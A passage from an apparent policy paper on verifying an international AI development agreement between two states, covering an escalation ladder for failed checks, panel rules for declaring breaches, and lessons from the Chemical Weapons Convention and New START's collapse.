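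The second examiner should not know which record the states are disputing. The joint commission could mix that record with nine ordinary ones and a planted violation, then ask for a verdict on each. The planted violation would also test whether the examiner can recognise one.

A repeated result is less conclusive here than in chemistry, where two laboratories that find the same nerve agent have largely settled whether it was there. When two examiners find the same mismatch, they have mostly ruled out a fault in their own equipment, but State B may still have made a false declaration, had a fault of its own or broken the rule.

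### A ladder of disclosure

Before the first check, the two states should agree on the steps to follow after a failure, who sees the evidence at each step and how long each step may take. They would take each further step only if the previous one had not settled the matter. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Step | What happens | What State A learns | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the test | The same machines run the check again | Nothing yet | 1 day |
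| 2. Use a second examiner | A separate team's software checks the record in the sealed room | Which record failed both checks | 3 days |
| 3. Open the record | Two examiners from third countries read the request, the answer and the settings | One of five findings: rule broken, fault, wrong declaration, bad test or undecided | 7 days |
| 4. Hold a joint technical review | Specialists from both states question State B's engineers and study a redacted account, under a chair from a third country | A short factual report, with each side's comments | 14 days |
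| 5. Refer to a political body | Representatives of the governments consider the report | The decision and the reasons for it | 5 days |

The first two steps should happen before any result leaves the room. A list of the ten failed records among 10,000 could disclose up to 111 bits a month, almost half the length of a typical encryption key. The second check would usually leave no more than one record a month on the list. State A should still receive the monthly total of false alarms, so it can ask questions if the number rises.

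The third step discloses little more than 2 bits, but it lets people read something secret for the first time. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the prover's own employees, who may already have access, and involving others only if necessary. State B's staff could help the examiners navigate the record, but the examiners should write the finding.

The fourth step resembles the consultative commissions that many arms-control treaties set up, where officials and experts from both sides discuss compliance. Baker and colleagues quote Krass, who wrote in 1985 that such continuing consultation was perhaps the most important form of cooperation. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. By February 2023 it had met 19 times, and the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying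 with New START Treaty* (2023).

While a case is open, State A could take more samples from the data centre in question. Baker and colleagues point out that the burden of such an investigation also gives an honest prover a reason to keep its records in order. In an extreme case, State A could demand that State B switch off some or all of its AI clusters until the investigation ends. That would stop any violation on those machines, but it would be very expensive if the alarm were false, so the states should reserve it for cases where there is evidence of imminent danger.

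State B might try to break the rule in many small ways, each too ambiguous to prove. To deter this, Baker and colleagues propose applying only part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability. The states could use the false-alarm rate to set the threshold for a response. With two independent checks, an honest State B would have two or more double alarms in the same year only about once in 150 years. A second undecided case within a year could therefore automatically lead to heavier sampling, without anyone having to declare a breach.

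### Who may declare a breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, assigns fact-finding and judgment to different bodies. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors report what they found and how well the inspected state cooperated. The executive council then considers whether that state broke the convention, and normally needs a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance. The conference of all members can suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures, and either the council or the conference can take a grave case to the United Nations. The council also considers whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so, and whether that state should pay some of the cost.

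State A and State B should keep the same separation between measurement and judgement. The examiner should report only the measurement, such as "No match", because saying "State B broke the agreement" is a judgement about law and intent that would expose the examiner to pressure from both governments.

Two states cannot settle a case by majority vote. In the MIRI draft treaty, the executive council decides whether a violation occurred and can order extra monitoring or make a state give up AI hardware. But the consensus rule that lets the accused state block an inspection would also let it block a finding against itself. A panel with one member from each state and three from third countries would avoid this. The accused state's member would not vote, and a finding would need three of the other four votes, so the accusing state would have to persuade at least two of the third-country members.

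The panel could establish the facts, but each government would still decide whether it felt safe. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective action it considers necessary. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling before acting.

The chemical convention's timetable would be too slow for AI. The council has 24 hours to forward a request for clarification, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass on the reply. If the answer is inadequate, a group of experts may examine the evidence. After 60 days without a resolution, the accuser can seek a special session of the conference, which needs the support of a third of the members and must normally meet within 30 days of the request. The whole process could take three months, and if State B released a new model every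 month, it would have replaced the disputed one three times by then. An accuser can go to the conference sooner if the matter is urgent, or ask for a challenge inspection at any time.

Faster tests would help only up to a point. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checking rises roughly in proportion to how often it is done. Saving a few hours on a test also achieves little if officials then deliberate for days. The steps in the ladder add up to 30 days, which is still long enough for State B to release another model.

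The panel could use the records and weights held in escrow to judge the old model after State B had replaced it. But withdrawing that model would achieve nothing if the public was already using its successor. The remedy should therefore also cover every model that State B derived from the disputed one, and the register should list those models. Until the case closed, each new version should have to pass the weapons test before release.

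### When one side dismisses the intermediary

New START's commission could not function once one side stopped attending. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume inspections after the pandemic. Russia then temporarily exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States replied that the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific conditions at specific sites. The commission was the natural place to settle this dispute, but Russia postponed the November meeting four days before the start and then refused to reschedule.

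In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the meeting. Both charges concerned procedure rather than the number of Russian warheads. The next month Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, though it promised to keep within the limits on weapons. The United States withheld its half-yearly data in March and stopped sending routine notifications in June, describing both steps as proportionate, reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They did not work, and the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia was still refusing inspections and commission meetings at the end of 2024.

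An AI agreement would have much less time to recover from such a refusal. New START allowed 45 days after the proposed date to convene a commission meeting. A data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's training threshold in about three days using all of its chips, compared with about 290 days using 1% of its capacity.

The agreement should therefore make it easy to replace an examiner but hard to end the whole system quickly. If State B accused an examiner of spying, it could have that person suspended at once, and the commission would draw a replacement from the standing pool. Ending the intermediary's role would require 90 days' notice, and the network taps and checks would continue during that time. If either state missed a meeting, the chair could proceed without that state.

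State B could still expel everyone and cut the cables. State A would notice quickly because the hashes would stop arriving, but an accidental break would look the same. The agreement could give State B six hours to restore the connection or switch off the servers behind it, and guards from a third country could confirm that it had done so. If State B did neither, State A could treat this as a breach of procedure and suspend State B's right to check State A's models until the intermediary returned.

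State A would keep the hashes it had already received, but without State B's data it could not use them for new checks. It would have good evidence up to the last completed check and almost none afterwards. It could reasonably plan its own defence on the assumption that State B was training a forbidden model, but it would not have proof.

If State A dismisses the intermediary, perhaps because it disliked a run of results favourable to State B, it should lose the right to treat missing evidence as a sign of guilt. State B could keep its records and let the third-country examiners continue the checks.
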